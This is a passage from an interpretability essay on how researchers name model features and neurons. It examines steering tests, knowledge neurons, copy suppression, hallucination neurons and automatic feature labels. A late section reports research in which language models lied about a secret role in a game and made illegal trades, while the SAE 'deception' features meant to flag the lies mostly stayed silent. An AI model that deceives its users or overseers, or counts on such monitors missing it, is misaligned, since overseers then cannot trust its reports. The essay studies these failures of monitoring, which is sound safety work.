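The 1.5 points are also about what one would expect if the effect grew in proportion to the edit. The extreme value is 113 units above the median and adds 12 points, so the natural value, about 11 units above the median, should add a little over 1 point. The results can be explained without the feature acting differently at extreme values. At this token, the feature may just have a weak effect, and its normal variation is too small for that effect to matter.

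The known-entity feature did no better in a test with nicknames. Across 500 pairs of names, Gemma answered questions 11.2 points more accurately when they used an entity's common name than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Che and Li copied the activation vector from the common-name question into the rare-name question, at the same layer and token, and accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the known-entity feature's value, accuracy changed by −0.2 points. The vector contained information that helps the model, but this feature didn't carry a noticeable share of it.

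### Installation, removal and rescue

A stricter test compares the edit with the difference that the name is supposed to explain. Che and Li matched each question about a known entity, c₀, with a similar question about an unknown one, c₁. Call the feature's natural values on these questions z₀ and z₁, and let Y(c, z) be the abstention rate on question c when the feature has value z. The natural difference is

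D = Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀).

Installation copies the value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question, and removal copies it the other way:

installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / D

removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / D

If installation is 1, the model abstains on known entities as often as it normally does on unknown ones. If removal is 1, the model abstains on unknown entities only as often as it normally does on known ones.

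Downstream rescue starts with a different edit, earlier in the model, that makes abstention on the unknown-entity question fall to some lower rate, Y_U. The researchers leave that edit in place and put the feature back to its original value at a later layer, which gives a rate Y_R. Rescue is the share of the loss that this recovers:

rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y_U]

On the ladder of claims, installation tests whether the component is sufficient for the behavior, while removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. Che and Li count the larger of the removal and rescue effects, since either is evidence that the model uses the component.

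| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Gemma abstained on 45 of 148 known-entity questions and 86 of 148 unknown-entity questions, a difference of 27.7 points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's natural values produced five more abstentions, about 3.4 points or 0.12 of the natural difference. The interval runs from −2.7 to 9.5 points, which includes zero but also extends to about a third of the natural difference. This feature is therefore unlikely to carry most of the difference at this token, but it could still carry some of it.

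A weak result is informative only if the test can detect a strong one. Che and Li checked this with the refusal direction, which raised refusals by 29 points when they set it to a natural value. But they made that edit at the last token of the prompt, and the prompts differed in whether they instructed the model to refuse. The known–unknown direction, which is the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities, is a better check because Che and Li tested it in the same model, at the same token and on the same 148 pairs as the published feature. Removing it lowered abstention by 17 points. So natural values at that token can affect abstention, and the published feature captures little of that effect.

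The agreement features come close to passing every test. Samuel Marks and colleagues had identified SAE features in a very small model, Pythia-70M, that help it match a verb to its subject, as in "the nurse is" and "the nurses are". Che and Li treated 147 of them as one component. They wrote new test sentences because the published test set reused the nouns on which the features had been labeled. The score was the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. It averaged 4.1 after singular subjects and −3.2 after plural ones. Setting the features to their singular-subject values in the plural sentences raised the average there from −3.2 to 3.7. Random sets of features, matched for number and how often they are active, moved the score by at most 0.65.

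This test was easier to pass, though. The edit changed the activations after each of the model's six layers, at the token from which the model predicts the verb, whereas a single feature on the last token of a name has to influence the output through eleven more layers and several more tokens. The name "agreement features" also applies only to the 147 features as a set, since the test didn't measure what any one of them does.

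### Why removal can miss a component that the model uses

In Llama, installing the known–unknown direction nearly reproduces the natural abstention rate, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it has a much larger effect than installing it. A researcher who ran only the removal test would therefore keep the name in Gemma and drop it in Llama, while one who ran only the installation test would do the reverse.

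Two imaginary circuits show how this can happen. One has two redundant parts, like the earlier example in which ablating either copy changed nothing, and the other needs both of its parts in order to abstain. In each circuit, both parts are 0 for a known entity and 1 for an unknown one. The table shows the effect of editing one part:

| Circuit | Set one part to 1 on a known entity | Set one part to 0 on an unknown entity |
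|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | Abstains (installation = 1) | Still abstains (removal = 0) |
| Both parts are necessary | Still answers (installation = 0) | Answers (removal = 1) |

The circuits use both parts, but each test detects this in only one circuit. In a real model, the duplicate could be at another token. Attention heads in earlier layers may already have copied the information from the name to later tokens, where an edit to the name no longer affects it. Self-repair in later layers can also hide the model's use of a component.

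Rescue can reveal redundancy. If either part is enough to cause abstention, an earlier edit that sets both to 0 stops it, and restoring one brings it back completely. Llama's rescue was only 0.26, so a simple duplicate doesn't fully explain its results.

Ferrando and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses the unknown-entity feature. They changed every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream so that none could write along the feature's direction, and abstention fell considerably. This doesn't contradict the small removal effect that Che and Li found, because their edit covers a single token, while Ferrando and colleagues' edit covers the whole model. The size of the edit also made a large difference for the refusal direction. But an edit to the whole model can do general damage, so it is good evidence of use only if removing random directions in the same way has less effect.

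### How the value is written in

"Setting a feature to its natural value" can mean more than one edit. An SAE has an encoder, which computes each feature's activation from the model's activation vector, and a decoder, which holds the directions that are summed to reconstruct that vector. Because the two don't match exactly, adding one unit along the unknown-entity feature's decoder direction raises the activation that the encoder computes by only about 0.28. Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units to raise that activation by one. The feature's weak effect at natural values is therefore not due to too small an edit.

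With 147 features the problem is harder, because changing one feature also changes what the encoder computes for the others. Che and Li tried two solutions. One adds the requested change along each decoder direction and accepts that the encoder will then compute values somewhat different from those requested. The other searches for a change to the activations that makes the encoder return the requested values almost exactly.

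| Edit to the agreement features | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add along the decoder directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Match the encoder's values | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The edit that matched the feature values more closely was less accurate at reproducing the behavior. This can happen because later layers take their input from the residual stream, and the SAE plays no part in the model's computation. Che and Li therefore want researchers to report which edit they used along with the result.

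A natural value can also end up in an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and take two points on its edge, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate occurs naturally. The same can happen when researchers install an unknown entity's value while the rest of the vector still belongs to LeBron James. Che and Li acknowledge that their tests don't exclude this.

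### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Researchers already had reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where something is located in a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject's name until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer returns. In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.92 to 0.001.

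They then found that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, did not work best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But when they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained less, and tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points. They conclude that where the model carries a fact is a different question from where a change can override it. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

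Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness. They re-examined Inference-Time Intervention, the method that steers the attention heads with the most accurate truth probes. With the original edit, the 16 selected heads passed the usual control by doing much better than 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as retraining the model. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited on their own, five worked this well, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

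The original control favored the selected heads because the edit came from the same activations as the probes, so a head that carries little information about truth also gives a poor steering direction. The trained edits have the opposite weakness, since training supplies information about truthful answers that the head may never have had. Because these edits also succeed at random heads, steering success can't show that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, though those heads may still matter when the model runs normally.

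### Dormant pathways

A small network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how an edit can work through a part that the network never uses. The network turns an input x into three activations and adds them up with different weights:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and only h₃ contributes to it. The weight on h₁ is zero, so h₁ has no effect. The second unit, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

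Running the network on 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we copy from the second run into the first only the part along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The value along this direction differs between the two runs because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂, and neither unit does both. The direction can still seem to carry the input, because copying h₃ gives the same output.

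Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model prefers "Mary" as the next word. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the names, and copying its value from a sentence with the names swapped reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. But copying the entire layer's activations increased the preference by 8 percent. The results were more consistent in the residual stream, where copying a direction reduced the preference by 141 percent and copying the entire vector reduced it by 124 percent. (A reduction above 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.) Makelov and colleagues think that dormant pathways also explain why ROME can rewrite a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

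Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. One test Makelov and colleagues use is to remove the part of a direction that the next step of the computation doesn't use and see whether the effect remains. In the small network, even h₃ fails this test. Copying 5 into the run on 1 along what is left of h₃ produces only 20 percent of the full change, for an output of 1.8. Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in just 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. These are good reasons not to rely on the test or give the GPT-2 direction too much weight, but they don't explain why copying one direction works better than copying the whole layer.

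Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer an explanation. They prove that when researchers split an activation vector into parts at right angles, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. If one direction contributes 46.7 and the whole vector contributes −8, the rest must contribute about −55. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the rest has an opposite effect, and training that rewards a larger effect will select such directions. In a task about movie reviews, a trained direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, rather than to maximize its effect, removed most of this excess. A team that has trained a direction should report the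 effect of copying the entire vector at the same place, and should be suspicious if the direction has a larger effect.

It is harder to say how often edits work through dormant pathways. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted pathways in four models, so they knew exactly which edits depended on them. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far edited activations are from natural ones, an obvious check, did worse than chance at identifying the edits that gave the right answer through a planted pathway.

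In their own check, Liu and Chen hold later neurons within the ranges they have on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a subject–verb agreement task, for one kind of trained direction that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the genuine one.

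The danger is real for directions that researchers find by training, but there is little sign of it in ordinary edits, as far as this check can detect. Liu and Chen didn't test vectors twice as long as the activations, so it is still unknown whether the published entity steering works through a dormant pathway.

### When control is enough

An engineer who wants a chatbot to abstain more often may not care how the model normally decides to abstain, because the edit by Ferrando and colleagues works either way. Grant and colleagues also argue that unnatural activations can invalidate a claim about the model's own mechanism without undermining a claim about what an edit does.

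This reply supports names for what the edit does, such as "a steering direction for abstention", stated with the strength and tokens used. It doesn't support "the feature that tells the model what it doesn't know", or "the abstention feature" if readers will take that to mean the model abstains because of it. If control is all that matters, there is little reason to name a particular place in the model, since Wang and Veitch got equally good control from randomly chosen heads.

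To be useful for control, an edit should make the model abstain on unknown entities and still answer questions about known ones. But the published steering also made Gemma decline to answer about a famous player. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, came closer with the same chat model by steering along a mixture of a direction that separates real from invented entities and a direction that promotes refusals. The model declined 73 percent of questions about places with obviously invented names and 60 percent of questions about more plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It wrongly declined only 1.8 percent of questions about real entities.

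Naming a component after what it detects requires different evidence from naming it after a behavior it affects. Galeone and colleagues found another SAE feature that was active on 88 percent of invented entities and on none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused. "Invented-entity feature" may be a good description of what activates it, but "refusal feature" would be wrong.

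They found one direction that both detects and controls the format of an answer. It separates plain JSON (a data format) from JSON inside a code block, and steering along it switched every answer to plain JSON. But they built this direction from the output weights for the opening symbols of the two formats and applied it in the last six layers. A direction that favors one opening symbol over the other, so close to the output, would almost have to both detect and control the format.

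The unknown-entity feature can keep the part of its name that describes what activates it, though the description is only roughly accurate. On 800 entities not used in the original search, Che and Li found that the feature ranked an unknown entity above a known one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for the known-entity feature was 87 percent.

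## Wording the name and correcting it later

The name "unknown-entity feature" is short enough to use in a sentence, but readers can't tell from it how reliably the feature picks out unknown entities or how little its ordinary values affect abstention. Whoever names a component should therefore write a longer entry first and derive the short name from it.

### A template with five parts

The entry should state what activates the component, what editing it changes, which inputs and model the results come from, which rival explanations the team tested, and which claim on the ladder the team is making. For the "truth neurons" that Li and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, it might look like this:

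| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What activates it | Not established. The team selected the neurons for their contribution to the correct letter. |
| What editing it changes | Setting all 37 neurons to zero lowers accuracy from 62 to 43 percent. |
| Inputs and model | TruthfulQA questions with two options, answered with a letter, on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rival explanations | Tested: a preference for one letter, and the loss of any 37 neurons. Not tested: trouble with choosing or writing a letter. |
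| Claim | Control |

A short name that fits this entry is "neurons whose removal lowers accuracy on two-option questions". It is clumsy, but every part of it refers to something the team measured. The team can add "truth" back if the neurons pass the tests that haven't been run yet, on free-form answers and other subjects.

The "reasoning feature" that made Llama-3.1-8B write out solutions when told to answer directly also needs a narrower name. "Feature that makes Llama-3.1-8B show its working" describes only the behavior the feature controls.

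The verbs used to describe a component need the same care as its name. Writers can use "is more active when" to report an association and "editing it raises" to report control. They should use "the model relies on" only after testing the component at values it takes naturally, and "represents" only after testing the chosen name against specific rivals.

### Knowledge neurons

Some well-known names would have needed less correction if they had been worded this way from the start. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and searched for the neurons that contribute most to the right answer. They found about four per fact. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.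 When they chose neurons only because they were highly active, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent.

Dai and colleagues had considered that some of these neurons might instead deal with grammar or particular words. They worded each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons shared by most of the wordings. They also collected web text and hid the answers. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that had originally mentioned both names in a pair, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first.

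Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. Their sentences had a blank where BERT had to choose between words like "that" and "those", as in "Carl cures those horses". The search worked just as well, finding one neuron for most of the singular cases and another for every plural case. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting", so Niu and colleagues think the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

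These edits rarely changed BERT's choice. At most 5.2 percent of its grammar predictions flipped. In an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, the success rate for facts ranged from 1.7 to 47.9 percent, depending on the model and data. A 29 percent drop in probability is often too small to change the top answer. If "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.43, for example, it may well still rank first.

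Niu and colleagues also tested whether an edited fact carries over to a synonym, as it should if the model knows the fact. They used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one layer's weights, to make a model recommend a lawyer for a toothache. When asked about "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist. They conclude that these layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

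The grammar result means that being found by the search is no evidence that a neuron deserves the word "knowledge". It doesn't refute the old name by itself, since one search could find knowledge neurons for facts and number neurons for grammar. Dai and colleagues had also found that facts of different kinds share almost no neurons, so the neurons are fairly specific. The toothache test is closer to what "knowledge" means, but it used a different edit. Until someone runs such tests on the neurons themselves, the evidence supports only "neurons that make a particular answer more likely in BERT".

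### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Another name changed because researchers looked at more kinds of text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Some attention heads copy the recipient's name to the output, and the paper calls them name movers. Others make that name less likely. The paper calls these negative name movers and speculates that they help the model "hedge".

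The name was accurate for this task, but it made the heads look like a hindrance and didn't explain why training would produce them. *Copy Suppression* gives an explanation for one head, 10.7, by examining it on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the names task, copying gives the right answer, so the same suppression hurts performance.

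The researchers sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head improves most, and 80 percent of the sample fitted this description. They then tested how much of the head's behavior it covers. They replaced the head's output with its average, except for the part that lowers the logits of words the model was about to repeat, and computed

share explained = 1 − D₁ / D₂.

D₁ is how far the model's predictions move under this edit, and D₂ is how far they move when the average replaces the head's whole direct effect. The share was 76.9 percent across the text and 88.1 percent in the 1 percent of it where the head matters most.

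That leaves about a quarter unexplained, and the researchers can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. Still, "copy suppression" is better than the old name on every part of the template. It describes an input, an effect and a range of text, and it also predicts the earlier result.

Other heads shouldn't get the new name without the same test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies a head that lowers the repeated name's score in each of three other models, and calls it the "mature suppressing head". Since the heads were found by a search on the names task, they may or may not suppress copying in general.

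### Hallucination neurons

Hallucination neurons kept their name after the explanation for them changed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by how much each neuron contributed. A penalty made the classifier ignore nearly all neurons. The H-Neurons are the ones it used as signs of a wrong answer, usually fewer than one in a thousand. On Gemma-3-4B, the classifier correctly judged 76.9 percent of new TriviaQA answers, compared with 62.0 percent for a classifier built on random neurons.

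Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally became more willing to

- accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- answer from a passage containing false information
- give up a correct answer when the user doubted it
- follow harmful instructions.

"H-Neurons" concludes that the neurons don't simply encode factual errors but reflect a general tendency to comply, even at the expense of the truth. The paper still keeps the "H", for "hallucination", in their name.

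"Over-compliance neurons" would also be a premature name. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison with random neurons for the classifier but not for the edits, so the edits might have made the model abandon correct answers more easily by damaging it. Damage is a poor explanation for the result on false passages, because finding the answer that a passage supports takes some skill. But the need for that skill makes the benchmark a doubtful measure of over-compliance. Its prompts ask the model to answer from the passage, so a team that started with this benchmark might have named the same neurons after reading comprehension.

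Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B with stricter labeling and confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers. Setting nine of them to zero lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, although removing neurons that cause hallucinations might be expected to raise it. Cavus and colleagues regard the drop as evidence of a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but zeroing random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 percent. Their significance test compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it doesn't show that the one-point difference between zeroing the selected neurons and zeroing random ones is real.

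The drop isn't good evidence against the name either, because the scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If the edit made the model say "I don't know" more often, accuracy could fall even as the model made fewer false statements. Counting refusals separately would show whether this happened.

Which neurons to include is also uncertain. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues found across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons outside the selection, and none was selected for all three sets. A classifier limited to a few neurons will select somewhat arbitrarily among those that carry the same information.

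In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers on six subjects in five models. A classifier ranked a wrong answer above a right one 78 percent of the time on its own subject, but only 56 percent on the others. Guessing would give 50 percent. They infer that each subject has its own hallucination neurons. However, the subjects also differ in format. One is open trivia, while others involve classifying financial statements or spotting vulnerable code. Gao and colleagues' classifiers, trained on trivia, mostly still worked on biomedical questions, which have a similar format.

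An entry for these neurons might read:

> In six open models, these neurons contribute more to wrong answers than to right ones on short factual questions. They also predict wrong answers better than random neurons do. Amplifying them generally raises compliance on four benchmarks, but we have not compared this edit with edits to random neurons or ruled out general damage to the model. We claim that the neurons are associated with wrong answers, and only provisionally that they control compliance.

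The short version is "neurons that predict wrong answers to factual questions".

### Labels that a language model writes

According to *DECODE* (2026), an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so most features have only the label that a language model wrote from the passages that activate them most.

Ronge and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Llama 3.1 with the automatic label "references to coffee". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" but still expressed the idea with words like "casket". If they had tried only sentences about drinks, steering would have seemed to confirm the label.

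They found other cases like this. A "Morocco" feature was active on other words containing "mor". A feature labeled as exposure to "hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset.

Yet the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", given to a feature in a middle layer, was mostly accurate. The feature was active on "espresso" and on words for coffee in German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee. The other coffee feature has nearly the same label but responds to a spelling rather than the subject. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses the general problem that one description can fit many features. Because even an accurate label may not identify the feature, the feature's number has to stay next to the label.

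*DECODE* describes how a feature may seem to track a concept but stay inactive on an arbitrary part of it, where another feature is active instead. The labeling model can't detect these exceptions from the passages it is given, because the feature is active in all of them.

Labels based only on a feature's strongest examples can also be misleading. In the forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a language model labeled 40 features from their top five examples, and a second model using those labels did little better than chance at recognizing the next ten. One feature's label was about Redbubble, an online shop for printed goods. Its top three examples mentioned Redbubble, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Forty features from one SAE can't establish how common this is, but anyone can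 repeat the check by reading further down a feature's list of examples.

The post proposes sorting features before labeling them:

| Type | Where to find the pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | In the text up to the most active token | "Dallas" |
| Output | In the text just after it | "say a capital" |
| Cross | Only in both together | Discussion of US states |
| Obscure | Nowhere obvious | No label |

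To classify a feature as input or output automatically, one could take the text just before the most active token in each example, turn each piece into a vector, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high average suggests an input feature. The same calculation on the text after the token would pick out output features. The post includes no test of this method.

The distinction is useful even without the automation, because whoever writes a label must choose between describing what activates the feature and describing what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats both kinds of description as hypotheses with different predictions. But the text that follows a token where the feature is active shows only a correlation. A feature could be active before the names of capitals without making them any more likely, so an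 output label also needs evidence from editing the feature or checking which tokens it promotes.

The survey recommends testing descriptions on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the real thing but should not activate the feature. For "references to coffee", a good hard negative is "coffin". If the feature activates on both words, "the letters 'coff'" would be an acceptable name. The survey also notes that a feature for a word may not activate when the same idea is expressed in different words.

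### Deception features that stay silent

A wrong label on a coffee feature does little harm. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labels that a safety team might want to rely on. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side, and gave each model that role and an invented record of the first rounds. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

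They then looked at SAE features in a Gemma model during such lies. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most cases. Only one related feature, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could suppress at least some topics.

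DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and some models played as few as two games. The labels may also be accurate in a narrower sense, since a feature can respond to text about deception without responding to a lie like "I am a Snail", which is not about deception. The labels may also not cover bluffing in a game that calls for it. But under any of these explanations, a monitor that relied on these features would have missed most of the lies.

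How much a silent feature proves depends on how often it is active during known lies. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is lying. Its deception feature is active in 10 percent of known lies and 1 percent of honest answers. If the feature stays silent, the chance of a lie is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092,

or 9.2 percent. The feature's silence has told the team almost nothing. A developer who cites such a feature in a safety report should give both rates next to its label, measured on lies by the same model in situations like those it will meet in use.

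DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, overall patterns of feature activity separated cases where a model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. They suggest that the features capture ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may only reflect that the model places an order in one group of cases, and calling them "ethics features" would again name them after the purpose of the test.

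### In defense of short names

"Neurons whose removal lowers accuracy on two-option questions" is too long a phrase for researchers to keep repeating. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* compares labels to variable names in a program, which let a reader see at a glance what something is for. A defender of these short names could add that everyone in the field knows the names are provisional, and that an engineer who only wants to steer a model needs a convenient name rather than a theory.

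Much of this is right, but the comparison with variable names is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who reads "deception feature" in an abstract can't check the name the way a programmer can by reading the code. And McDermott complained in 1976 that names mislead even people who have the code.

Provisional names also tend to last. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of how GPT-2 Small handles the names task. The description lists head 10.7 as a "negative name mover". The name still fairly describes the head's effect on this task, but it does not show that the head has a wider role.

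A name for the effect is at least as convenient for the engineer. "Abstention steering vector" is short, and a colleague can tell from it what will happen when they use the vector. "Copy suppression head" and "number neuron" are about as short as "truth neuron" but imply much less.

A reasonable compromise is to use a short name in conversation and print the component's number and full entry where the name first appears. The entry can include the result that would make the team change the name. If the team does change it, they should print the old name beside the new one for a while. *Copy Suppression* does this by stating that its heads include the "negative name mover heads" of earlier work, so anyone who searches for the old name will also find the correction.
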